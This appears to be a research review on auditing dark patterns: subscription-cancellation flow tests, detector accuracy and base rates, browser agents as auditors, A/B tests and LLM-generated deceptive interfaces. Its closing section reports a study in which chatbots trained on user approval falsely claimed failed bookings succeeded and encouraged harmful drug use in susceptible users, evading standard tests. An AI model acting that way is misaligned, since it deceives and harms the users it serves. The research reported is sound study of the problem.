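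*Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancellation flow at the German newspaper Rheinische Post in which the button colours switched between screens. The first screen showed "Cancel subscription" in white and "Manage subscription" in yellow. On the next screen, "Cancel subscription" was yellow, and the white button, "Return", abandoned the cancellation. A customer who had just clicked white to cancel could easily click it again and leave the flow by mistake. A program that compared only the buttons on the second screen would wrongly classify the design as favouring cancellation.

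Researchers can assess how hard a service is to cancel without buying anything by reading what it says about cancellation. Mathur and colleagues labelled 31 shopping sites "hard to cancel" although their crawler never made a purchase, so they must have relied largely on the shops' statements. For example, the Sportsman's Guide buyers' club was easy to join online, but its terms required members to phone customer service to leave. The lingerie shop Savage X disclosed a similar rule before purchase.

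Reading the terms takes little effort and is enough to catch a requirement that customers cancel by phone, but it doesn't show how many screens an online cancellation takes or what appears on them. Every European newspaper that Sheil and colleagues signed up for explained somewhere on its website how to cancel, yet many placed surveys and offers in the cancellation process.

### How a flow test works

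Sheil and colleagues created five fictitious customers, who lived in Germany, the Netherlands, the UK, Texas and California. Each tried to subscribe to ten popular news services from their own country, and the three Europeans also tried the American ones. The team worked through the same steps each time:

1. **Set up the customer.** Each persona had its own browser profile, a connection that made it appear to be at home, and a virtual payment card with a low limit.
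2. **Subscribe.** With a screen recorder running, the tester chose the shortest term and the lowest price above zero, and noted what personal information the site demanded and whether it disclosed automatic renewal.
3. **Cancel before the next payment.** If an exit survey appeared, the tester first tried to submit it blank, to find out whether it was mandatory.
4. **Count.** The tester counted the clicks that led to a new page or task on each path, and recorded offers, surveys, phone calls and confirmation emails.

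In Bloomberg's flow, for example, joining took three clicks and leaving took ten. To cancel, the customer had to open the account page and then the subscription page, click "Contact Support to Cancel", read a help article, start a chatbot and type in a name. Inside the chat, the customer chose "Manage my Subscription" and "Cancel Subscription", turned down a discount, confirmed the decision and answered a mandatory survey. The help article, chatbot and survey are detours, since a company can stop a payment without them. The discount and confirmation make customers repeat a decision they have already made.

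### What the newspaper test found

In January and February 2023, the personas managed to start 67 subscriptions on 34 websites of newspapers from their own countries, and could cancel 63 of the subscriptions online. The click averages leave out subscriptions that ended in a phone call.

| Persona | Subscriptions | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel | Exit survey | Phone call required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
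| Germany | 8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8 | 1 |
| UK | 8 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Texas | 9 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9 | 1 |
| California | 9 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8 | 0 |

The average gap is only one to two and a half clicks. But of the 39 of these flows with a count for both directions, only 9 took no more clicks to cancel than to subscribe. The other 30 would fail a parity rule that allowed no extra clicks, the standard California's regulator applied to Honda. Sheil and colleagues left out the clicks needed to create an account. Counting them would lengthen the sign-up path and let more newspapers pass. The researchers warn that companies could exploit this by making sign-up longer.

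The number of clicks is also a poor measure of how hard it is to cancel. The Daily Wire took only four clicks, among the fewest in the study, but customers had to answer three survey questions and type "CONFIRM". The Financial Times showed departing customers a yearly plan, already selected, above a button labelled "Confirm change". A single click on that button bought the yearly plan, and the button to cancel was at the bottom of the page. The Washington Post took six clicks but made "Continue to cancel" more prominent than the option to stay.

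Testers also have to decide how many clicks are too many. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), a study of requests under the California Consumer Privacy Act, treated nine or more clicks as excessive because that was one standard deviation above the average. This method identifies the unusually bad sites in a sample but, like any comparison within an industry, misses a burden that all the sites share.

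The tester's location can affect the result. Wall Street Journal subscribers in California, Germany and the Netherlands could cancel online, while those in Texas and Britain had to phone. California requires companies that sell subscriptions online to let customers cancel online, and Texas had no such rule. The Journal evidently already offered online cancellation elsewhere, so requiring a phone call in Texas was hardly a technical necessity. Sheil and colleagues are rightly more cautious about country averages, since differences between countries could also come from their markets.

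Detailed rules don't guarantee compliance either. Since July 2022, German law has required a clearly labelled cancellation button, followed by no more than one further step. Only three of the eight German newspapers met that limit. Sheil and colleagues also cite a 2022 check by a federation of consumer organisations, which found no cancellation button on 349 of about 840 German websites.

Making cancellation easy would not help subscribers who never try to cancel. According to research by Einav and colleagues, cited in the newspaper study, subscribers to ten services were more likely to cancel in months when their payment cards were replaced. Some people evidently stay subscribed because it requires no action, and testing a cancellation flow cannot measure this inertia.

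### Payment cards, addresses and phone calls

The personas attempted 80 subscriptions, and 13 failed. The Los Angeles Times rejected all five personas, possibly because it detected the disguised connection. Barron's blocked the three European personas because of their location, two German newspapers required a real German address, and three other publications refused the virtual card or the account behind it. A study that drops such sites can miss dark patterns in their cancellation flows.

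The tester could cancel four subscriptions only by phone. Three calls took about three minutes each, but the Dutch newspaper NRC kept the tester on hold for ten. The Wall Street Journal's representative asked for an email address and either a postal address or the last digits of the payment card, so a tester with an invented identity needs to keep consistent records. Sheil and colleagues note that a call can be impossible for people with impaired hearing. They also cite a survey in which people with mental health problems were three times as likely to avoid cancelling if they had to phone.

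Flow tests are also slow. The 67 subscriptions cost €413 and took one person about two months of work. At that rate, one person would need about 28 years to test the 11,286 shops in the 2019 crawl, which explains why these studies cover dozens of services rather than thousands.

The results also go out of date. When one of the researchers tried to cancel a New York Times subscription in December 2023, the online cancellation option they had recorded in January was gone. Companies also run A/B tests, so two customers who join on the same day may see different flows. Repeating the test with several accounts would catch some of these differences, at a proportionally higher cost.

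### Browser agents as testers

A browser agent is a language model connected to a web browser. It reads each page, selects what to click or type, and repeats this until it determines that the task is finished. Unlike a conventional crawler, it doesn't need a separate script for every site, so it could greatly reduce the work of testing flows.

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, sent an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to find out how a Californian could request a copy of their data. The agent opened the forms and recorded what they required, but never submitted a request.

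For comparison, a researcher went through 100 of the sites by hand. Two people then labelled 20 of the recordings independently, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.52. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.74 on another 20, and one of them labelled the rest.

The agent's software recorded 95% of the 100 flows as finished. Under a stricter check, which required the agent to report any obstacle it had met, the figure was 87%. On the other 356 sites, the stricter check lowered the rate from 89% to 79%. The software sometimes recorded a success when the agent had stopped partway through a form without opening the next page.

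Instructions made a large difference to the labels. Given only definitions of eight types of dark pattern, the agent had a precision of 61% and a recall of 60%. With examples and worked reasoning in the prompt, these rose to 88% and 74%. However, many of the examples came from the same 100 sites that Sun and colleagues used for the test, so the agent may do worse on new ones. Its scores also varied by type:

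| Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | 95% | 91% |
| Visual prominence (something distracting competes with what the user needs) | 84% | 100% |
| Conflicting information | 96% | 71% |
| Privacy maze | 62% | 73% |
| Hidden information | 85% | 41% |

The agent did best when the evidence was on one screen and worst when it had to combine evidence from several, even though combining evidence across screens is the main reason to use an agent. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model loses or compresses its record of earlier pages. The agent also failed to open some collapsed sections that contained the relevant text. It reported hidden information in 21% of the flows it completed on the 356 new sites. If its error rates were the same there as in the test, the true figure would be about 44%.

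A better language model would solve only some of these problems. Browser crashes, network faults and similar breakdowns caused 27% of the incomplete flows, and security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, caused another 26%. Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise the agent to get past these measures. They also excluded incomplete flows from the results, including those where the agent never found a way to make a request. Some of those flows may have been the hardest to navigate, so the method probably misses some extreme cases.

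Testing cancellations would be even harder because the agent would need an account, a payment card and permission to make binding purchases, and a mistake could cost money.

### Browser agents as targets

A tester has to notice a manipulative design without giving in to it. *SusBench* inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real consumer websites and set 313 tasks for five agents. It also tested 29 people, most of whom did not notice the changes to the pages. Both people and agents were especially susceptible to preselection, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more overt designs.

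An agent with these weaknesses could click "Confirm change" at the Financial Times, buy the yearly plan and report that it had cancelled. A tester therefore needs evidence other than the agent's own report. Confirmation emails would be enough in most cases, but about one in ten of the newspaper cancellations produced none. The most reliable check is whether the card is charged again, although this can take a month or, for a yearly plan, much longer.

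Another safeguard is to test the agent on flows whose tricks are already known. *DECEPTICON* supplies control pages without dark patterns, uses archived copies so that every agent sees the same site, and includes only dark patterns that an agent can avoid. It measures task success separately from whether the dark pattern worked. Both measures are necessary because an agent can book the right flight and still pay for unwanted insurance. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs misleading charts with faithful ones for a similar purpose. A developer could do the same with cancellation flows, pairing each flow that contains a trick with a version that doesn't, and discard any agent that reached a different result when the trick was present.

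*SusBench* suggests that agents could stand in for people when researchers evaluate deceptive designs. That might work for trick wording, which misled both agents and people, but it is less convincing for long cancellation flows. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern, notes that people often abandon a goal when an interface frustrates them. An agent can click through ten screens and count them, but its success doesn't show how many customers would have given up.

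### The Amazon Prime case

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over its paid membership programme, Prime, alleging that the company had signed people up without their consent and deliberately made cancellation hard. The FTC counted at least six clicks to cancel. Sheil and colleagues report that Amazon had already agreed in July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, to let European customers cancel in two clicks. American customers did not get that option until April 2023, so for about nine months a test of the cancellation flow would have given different results in Europe and the US.

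The FTC also cited internal remarks, which flow tests could not have uncovered. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* quotes some of them, including one that called subscription driving "a bit of a shady world".

A jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the FTC and Amazon settled on its fourth day (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The company said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*, 2025). Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether a six-click path was illegal.

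According to the law firm Willkie (2025), Amazon must give customers a clear way to decline Prime, disclose the terms prominently, and offer an easy cancellation process similar to the one for joining. Under the settlement, quoted in FOX 13 News' *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*, the process also "must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming". This limits the total effort of cancelling, which a rule requiring only that cancelling be as easy as joining would not do.

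### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC sued Amazon under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires a "simple" way to stop recurring charges but doesn't define "simple". In October 2024 the agency adopted a more specific rule, known as click-to-cancel. It required sellers to disclose the important terms, obtain express consent before charging, and make cancelling at least as simple as joining, through the same medium. Mondaq's *I’m Not Dead Yet* gives the example of a customer who joins with one click in an app and must be able to cancel with one click in the app.

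The Wall Street Journal sold subscriptions online to Texans who could cancel only by phone, so it would have failed the requirement to let customers cancel through the same medium they used to sign up. Bloomberg let customers cancel online, but requiring three clicks to join and ten to leave would have been hard to defend. The one-click gaps would have been more arguable, because "at least as simple" could refer to clicks, minutes or mistakes.

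The main requirements never took effect. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, annulled the rule because the FTC had not done a required preliminary regulatory analysis. *I'm Not Dead Yet* adds that the court found the agency had exceeded its authority, but Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) describes the decision as largely procedural and says it did not address the rule's merits. If Mondaq's account is right, the FTC could adopt the same requirements again by following the proper steps.

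The FTC did not appeal. It restarted the process in March 2026 by asking the public whether a new rule was needed and what it should contain. Until the agency adopts one, the 1973 version applies, which covers only plans that send customers goods unless they refuse them. The FTC can still sue under the Act it used against Amazon, and it brought a case over Uber's subscription service in 2025. Some local governments have moved faster, including New York City, which adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, 2026, *click to cancel*).

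Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) reports that complaints about negative option subscriptions rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. It also lists the data the FTC has requested, including how long customers take to cancel by each method, broken down by percentile. A company can calculate these times from its records of thousands of cancellations, whereas Sheil and colleagues usually had one attempt per persona at each newspaper. The percentiles would also show how long the slowest customers take, which an average would hide.

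## What automated detectors miss

A program often can't reach the screen where a dark pattern appears, just as the newspaper testers could not start some of their subscriptions. In other cases it reaches the screen but needs more than one visit, or information that isn't in the interface, to identify the pattern.

### Screens the program never reaches

Log-in screens are the main obstacle in mobile apps. *MobileViews* (2024), which describes a large collection of app screens, reports that an automatic exploration tool was tested on 86 popular apps from Google Play. The tool worked properly on only 16, and log-in or registration screens blocked most of the rest.

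A gap this large can make a prevalence figure almost meaningless. Suppose 8 of the 16 apps had a dark pattern. Among all 86, the share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other apps had it, to 91%, if all of them did. Reporting 50% for all 86 would assume that apps requiring an account resemble those that don't, but they probably differ, since an app with accounts can make them hard to delete.

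Automated detectors often miss website screens that are deep in a flow. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) attributes its detector's misses mainly to pages that change several clicks into a visit, beyond the crawler's scripted path, and to flows behind a paywall. Sun and colleagues built a browser agent that failed to complete some flows. In 24% of those failures, it found the form for requesting personal data but could not bring up all of its fields. In another 8%, the instructions were in a format it couldn't use, such as certain PDFs.

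A program can also reach the right page but receive a different version from the one a customer would get. Mathur and colleagues ran all their crawls from Princeton University, so they recorded only what shops showed visitors there. One supplier in their data, Qubit, advertised activity messages tailored to shoppers' preferences and backgrounds. A crawler with no shopping history may receive only a generic message. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026), which presents a consent-banner detector called UMBRA, adds that a banner's code can differ between phones and computers, and that sites can disguise their code to evade detection.

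### Patterns that one snapshot cannot show

Nagging means repeating a request, which a single screenshot can't show because the first request to rate an app looks the same as the tenth. UIGuard and AidUI, the two screenshot detectors from 2023, both cover nagging, with F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.62 in their developers' tests. They can recognise only the kind of pop-up that apps tend to repeat. To detect the repetition, a program would have to dismiss the request, keep using the app and count how often the request came back.

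Detecting a misleading reference price, such as "was £80, now £60" for a lamp that never cost £80, requires a price history. A crawler could build one by saving the price every day, but it would have to start before the sale began.

Checking more screens gives a detector more chances to find a dark pattern, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. In *DECEPTICON*, language models checked each step of a web task for dark patterns. Every model correctly identified the pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks, but accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32% to 71%. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless screens and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-screen flows.

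### Facts outside the interface

Detecting a deceptive claim may require data on the company's server, such as actual stock levels or visitor counts. The regulatory practitioners Rossi and Parkin studied need more than the interface to assess most illegal practices. They often need the code, and sometimes information from the business.

Automated detectors can miss address book leeching. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, its malicious purpose may become apparent only in later interactions. A service that keeps a user's contacts could request them with the same screen as one that uses them once to find friends.

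Other cases depend on what the user understood. According to the same study, "complex language" has no benchmark. A program can count long words, but only a test with readers can show whether they understand the terms.

The table lists what an investigator would have to observe for some common types.

| Dark pattern | Observation needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmshaming | Wording of the refusal | Reaching the screen |
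| False hierarchy | Size, colour and position of the competing options | Versions differ between devices and users |
| Preselection | State of the box before anyone touches it | A screenshot doesn't show who ticked it |
| Sneak into basket | Cart contents compared with a log of what the program added | The program must fill a cart, sometimes during a particular promotion |
| Hidden costs | First price shown and final total | Reaching the last page of the checkout |
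| Hard to cancel | Every step of joining and leaving | Needs an account and a payment |
| Nagging | How often a request returns after a refusal | Needs many sessions |
| False countdown timer | The offer after the timer expires | Needs a later visit |
| Misleading reference price | Prices before the sale | Monitoring must start early |
| False low-stock message | Actual stock | The shop holds the data |
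| Address book leeching | What the service does with the contacts | The company holds the data |
| Complex language | Whether the intended readers understand it | Needs a test with readers |

### How many types the tools cover

*A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, by Meng Li, Liming Nie and colleagues, extends a 2024 conference paper and examines which of 68 types of dark pattern eight automated or partly automated tools could detect. The list of types comes from 113 publications, of which 87 were selected from 904 results in four academic databases and 26 were found by following citations.

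Together, the eight tools covered 31 of the 68 types, or about 46%. No single tool covered more than 15, and one covered only disguised adverts. Tools that read text covered 22 types and tools that read images covered 19, with 10 types covered by both, so combining text and images would help more than improving either alone. Of the 30 types in the public data sets, six had fewer than ten examples each.

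The figure of 31 is generous because the researchers recorded what each tool's developers claimed and did not run the tools. One tool counts as covering forced registration even though only 1 in 25 of its detections of that type was correct (4% precision).

The study attributes the gaps to the complexity of some dark patterns, the many forms that others take, and a shortage of examples. These reasons don't explain every gap, and researchers may simply not have tried to detect some patterns. None of the eight tools covered infinite scrolling, which a program could test by scrolling, or important information in the wrong language, which ordinary language-detection software could probably find.

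Later tools have filled some of the gaps. Sun and colleagues built an agent that checks for eight types of dark pattern, five of which no earlier tool covered. These five include privacy mazes and conflicting information, and they raise the total covered to at least 36. However, the agent missed most cases of hidden information, another of the five. Shi and colleagues' DPGuard system covers 21 types, more than any of the eight earlier tools.

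UMBRA has rules for 19 patterns in consent banners, but its developers acknowledge that it may miss new kinds of manipulation until someone updates the rules. *Understanding the Sneaky Patterns of Pop-up Windows in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2025) describes Poker, which mainly extends detection to more screens by exploring apps automatically and interacting with the pop-ups it finds. The screenshot system built by Jang and colleagues only finds interface components, so it adds no detectable types of dark pattern.

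### Rare patterns and false alarms

Figures from the 2019 crawl show how far rarity can lower a detector's precision. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sites. If *p* is the share of sites that have the pattern, then:

precision = 0.90*p* ÷ (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

Mathur and colleagues found at least one dark pattern on 1,254 of their 11,286 shops, but they found unrequested items in the cart on only 7. Applying the same detector to 11,286 sites at these two rates, and at the rate in a balanced test set, gives very different results:

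| Sites with the pattern | Real cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,643 (50%) | 5,079 | 282 | 95% |
| 1,254 (11.1%) | 1,129 | 502 | 69% |
| 7 (0.06%) | 6 | 564 | 1% |

In the last row, someone would have to check 570 alarms to find six real cases. The crawl probably missed some shops that add items, but even with 70 of them, the precision would be only about 10%. For at least half the alarms to be correct with only 7 such shops, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless shop in 1,800, instead of one in 20.

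### How test sets hide the problem

Many test sets, like the first row of the table, have about as many pages with dark patterns as without. Mansur and colleagues tested their detector, AidUI, on 258 screenshots with dark patterns and 243 without. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* reports a precision of 91% and a recall of 88% on 1,050 pages with dark patterns and 1,050 without, which implies that its detector flagged about 9% of the harmless pages. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 56% if 11.1% of pages had dark patterns.

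Readers can make this correction if a paper reports recall and the false-positive rate, because neither depends directly on how common the pattern is. But the false-positive rate depends on which harmless examples the researchers chose. In the same study, the false alarms came from assertive marketing pop-ups, cookie banners and screens that introduce new users to a service. These are common on real websites, so a test set with few of them will make a detector look more reliable than it is.

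The way researchers collect examples can also make the task easier. Jang and colleagues searched the parts of each service most likely to contain dark patterns, such as payment and cancellation, and captured screens where the patterns "clearly appeared". They took harmless examples from government websites. A classifier trained on these images might learn to distinguish commercial sites from government ones instead of recognising dark patterns, though this doesn't affect the researchers' own system.

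Small test sets are a particular problem for rare patterns. If a detector flagged none of AidUI's 243 harmless screenshots, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, or about 140 false alarms on the 2019 shops. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,800 would take about 5,400 harmless examples with no false alarms. Researchers also tend to drop rare types because they have too few examples to score. Sun and colleagues found 14 types on their 100 hand-checked sites and excluded the 6 that appeared fewer than 20 times. This was statistically reasonable, but it means the reported scores cover only the common types.

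### Disputed labels

A detector's score can't be more reliable than the labels behind it. In *Circumvention by design* (2020), reviewers checked 300 consent notices on news websites for the five strategies in Gray et al.'s 2018 classification, with an inter-rater reliability of 67%. The study attributes the disagreement to overlapping categories, descriptions without enough detail to apply, and reviewers paying attention to different things. If the 67% is simple agreement, a program that copied one reviewer perfectly would score 67% against the other.

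Removing the notices that reviewers disagreed about from the test set raises a detector's score without improving the detector. Suppose reviewers disagreed about a third of the notices, and a detector is right on 95% of the others but matches the chosen label on half of the disputed ones. Leaving out the disputed notices would raise its score from about 80% to 95%. The lower score is a better guide to performance on real notices, many of which are borderline.

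*Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) kept disputed cases, labelling a banner "possible" when only one of two reviewers saw a dark pattern. This is more honest than discarding them, but it showed that nagging and sneaking had almost no confirmed cases, so a model had very few examples of either to learn from.

More precise names don't necessarily make dark patterns easier to recognise. In *Defending Against the Dark Arts*, expert reviewers looked for 69 named types on social media and recognised 31 of them. They found broadly described types easier to recognise than specialised ones, and had particular difficulty when two taxonomies used the same name, such as confirmshaming.

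### Which remedies help with which misses

User reports can cover screens that a crawler never reaches, such as those behind a log-in or after a purchase. Mathur and colleagues suggested combining a browser extension that warns of dark patterns with user submissions and community-maintained lists like those ad blockers use. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) proposes a wider scheme in which users report dark patterns and how they reacted, designers explain their intentions, and outside developers contribute detectors. Designers could supply evidence of intent that a crawl cannot collect, but those responsible for the worst designs are unlikely to volunteer it.

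People can only report the dark patterns they notice. Most participants in the *SusBench* study missed the ones that the researchers had added to familiar websites, so user reports will probably include many annoying pop-ups and few covert designs. These reports are useful for finding cases but not for estimating how common a practice is, because popular services will attract more reports regardless of their design.

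Volunteers could donate browsing data without having to spot dark patterns themselves. A program would record the screens they see, including personalised offers and pages that appear only after payment, and a detector would search the recordings afterwards. Mathur and colleagues suggested collecting post-purchase dark patterns from users but did not try it. The recordings would contain addresses, messages and bank details, which the program would have to remove before anything left the volunteer's device. People willing to install such a program may also differ from other customers, and companies may show them different offers.

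Repeated visits help detectors catch patterns that unfold over time, such as false timers and price changes. They do little to reduce false alarms, because a detector that mistakes a harmless cookie banner for a dark pattern once will probably do so again.

People can filter out false alarms by reviewing what a detector flags. Sun and colleagues recommend that agents flag possible dark patterns, with evidence, and that people decide the borderline cases. Their agent cost about $0.52 per website, so checking 11,286 sites would cost about $5,900. At two minutes each, a person could then review the 570 alarms for the rare pattern in about 19 hours, compared with about 376 hours for all the sites.

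Reviewers' mistakes make review less effective. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the 564 false alarms, 28 of them will remain alongside the six real cases, so only about 18% of the confirmed cases will be real. A second reviewer with the same error rate would raise this to about 80% if the two made independent mistakes, but they may not, because ambiguous designs tend to mislead both.

Reviewing the sites a detector flags also doesn't find the cases it missed. This pattern is so rare that even a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sites would probably contain none. Sampling the sites most likely to use the pattern, such as shops that sell insurance with electronics, would find more cases but wouldn't show how many the detector missed elsewhere.

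## Manipulative designs that nobody intended

Finding a dark pattern doesn't show that anyone set out to make it. Companies often use A/B tests to see which version of a page gets more of some result, such as purchases. A mistaken purchase usually counts the same as any other, so the version that causes more mistakes can win.

### How a test can pick the worse version

Suppose a shop sells a coffee subscription. Version A of its page has a notice beside the "Buy" button that the charge repeats every month. A designer who wants a tidier page makes version B, which moves the notice to the bottom. The shop shows each version to 10,000 visitors.

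| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 500 (5.0%) | 600 (6.0%) |
| Buyers who regret the purchase | 10 (2% of buyers) | 150 (25% of buyers) |
| Willing purchases | 490 (4.9%) | 450 (4.5%) |

The shop adopts version B because it sells a fifth more, although willing purchases have fallen and 15 times as many people buy something they regret. Nobody asked for a misleading page. The designer wanted less clutter, and the analyst chose the version with more sales.

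The test compares *s*, the share of visitors who buy. If *r* is the share of buyers who regret the purchase, the share of visitors who bought willingly is *s*(1 − *r*). B sells to 6.0% of visitors, so its share of willing buyers falls below A's if more than about 18% of its buyers regret the purchase. If only 2% did, B would be a real improvement, but the sales figures would be the same.

Counting refunds would help only if customers asked for them before the test ended, and someone who overlooked the monthly charge might not notice it until the second bill. Asking buyers would work better. The shop needs about 8,200 visitors per version to detect the difference in sales at the usual statistical settings. But the gap between regret rates of 2% and 25% is so large that asking a few dozen buyers of each version would probably be enough to detect it.

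Repeated testing can compound the problem because the winning version of each test becomes the starting point for the next. A page can collect many small changes that each raised sales by confusing a few more people, even though nobody approved a deceptive page.

### What companies' own tests have shown

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the ticket marketplace StubHub showed some users the mandatory fees upfront and others only late in the purchase. According to Deceptive Patterns, several million people took part, and those who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase. Late fees also led people to choose more expensive tickets, partly because prices were harder to compare.

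StubHub's experiment randomly assigned which users saw the full price upfront, so it provided the comparison with fully informed users that Mathur and colleagues' definition requires. An analyst who looked only at revenue would have recommended hiding the fees. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub, accusing it of misleading customers with hidden fees.

Clicks can be as misleading a measure as revenue. The FTC (2022) alleged that the credit services company Credit Karma learned from A/B tests that people were more likely to click on offers that said "preapproved" than on those that said they had "excellent" odds. Lenders turned down nearly a third of the people who applied for the "preapproved" offers, according to a news report collected by Deceptive Patterns. Click rates don't measure later rejections or the damage that an unnecessary application can do to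 a credit score.

The tests identified the more effective wording, but according to the FTC, Credit Karma knew what was happening when it decided to keep that wording. The FTC said that the company's training materials told customer service staff to expect questions from people whom lenders had declined, and its complaint alleged that Credit Karma used the claim "deliberately". The company had to pay $3 million.

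The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) against Amazon describes a mobile page on which a yellow button offering free two-day delivery also enrolled the customer in Prime. An arrow next to the button revealed more of the terms. Customers who aimed for the arrow but tapped the button became members, and the following page gave them no way to remove Prime. A count of new members would include these accidental enrollments.

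Such a count also makes the problem expensive to fix. In the coffee example, switching back from B to A would look like a 17% drop in sales. According to Willkie, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled about 35 million people without their knowledge and that internal documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups. It also alleged that executives slowed, avoided or reversed changes that would have reduced these enrolments, and quoted a draft memo expressing concern about a "shock" to business performance from "clarifying" the process.

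Both FTC cases ended in settlements, and in both the company allegedly knew about the problem. They are therefore better evidence that companies keep profitable mistakes than that they make them innocently. StubHub's experiment shows that hiding a cost can improve results on an ordinary revenue measure. None of this establishes how often companies adopt dark patterns without noticing, and a company that doesn't notice is unlikely to leave a record of it.

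### Shopping pages written by language models

Language models can also produce manipulative designs without being asked to. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which 20 people used ChatGPT to make product or checkout pages. Every page contained at least one dark pattern.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in 2025 with four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. They told each model to act as an expert web developer and code 15 parts of a shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a membership cancellation form. A third of the prompts added nine business goals, including "maximize conversion rate" and "minimize bounce rate". Another third added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback, and the rest added nothing. They ran each combination six times, producing 1,080 components.

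The four designers labelled the results with Gray and colleagues' ontology. They disagreed a good deal at first, then wrote a handbook with clearer criteria, and their final agreement averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. A label counted only if at least two of them chose it. They found a deceptive design in 603 components (55.8%) and two or more in 30.6%.

The rate of deceptive designs depended most on what the model was building. All 72 banners for current deals had one, as did 96% of membership sign-up forms and 82% of cancellation forms, compared with 6% of search panels. Among the models, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46%, and Gemini had the highest, at 61%.

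Business goals raised the rate by about 16 percentage points, although none of the nine asked for deception. Usability rules lowered it by about 6 points, which was not a statistically significant change. A second study therefore tried prompts aimed more directly at the problem, using six kinds of component and only the models with the highest and lowest rates:

| Instruction added to the prompt | First study | Second study |
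|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business goals | 68.3% | – |
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | – | 48.6% |
| Six rules describing such patterns | – | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules on human values, such as privacy and informed consent | – | 38.9% |

Chen and colleagues call the human values prompt the most effective, but the second study had only 72 components per prompt, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.21). The whole improvement came from Gemini, which produced 22 deceptive components with no added instruction and 11 with the human values prompt. DeepSeek-V3 produced 17 in both cases. Newer models may respond differently.

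The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. About a fifth of the 1,061 deceptive designs were colour choices, such as a bright red or green button that encouraged people to click. Another 114 left out information, often a privacy policy on a sign-up form, which a real shop might link to elsewhere on the page. A regulator would probably ignore many of these. Other designs are serious, such as cancellation forms that only let people pause their membership.

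Chen and colleagues also compared their results with the 2019 crawl. Visual and layout tricks made up 63% of the models' deceptive designs but 6% of those the crawl found on real shops, which mostly used urgency and social pressure. The researchers suggest that models rely more on appearance than human designers do. The crawl is a poor basis for that conclusion, because it could easily miss visual tricks.

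### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot's developer can measure success by people's approval, as a shop does by sales. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the scores come from users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, a response that merely pleased the user can score as high as one that helped.

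Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output, and they rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error. After training, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

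In another setting, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. An A/B test that averaged over all users would barely show the harm. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, didn't detect it either.

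Two remedies did less than expected. Mixing in safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but made it more likely to steer users away from booking, a subtler behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the filter often missed subtle cases, so training still reinforced them.

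The users were artificial, the researchers wrote some of their weaknesses into the simulation, and the conversations had only one or two turns. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but don't estimate how common it is in products. A concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which involved real people, found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions.

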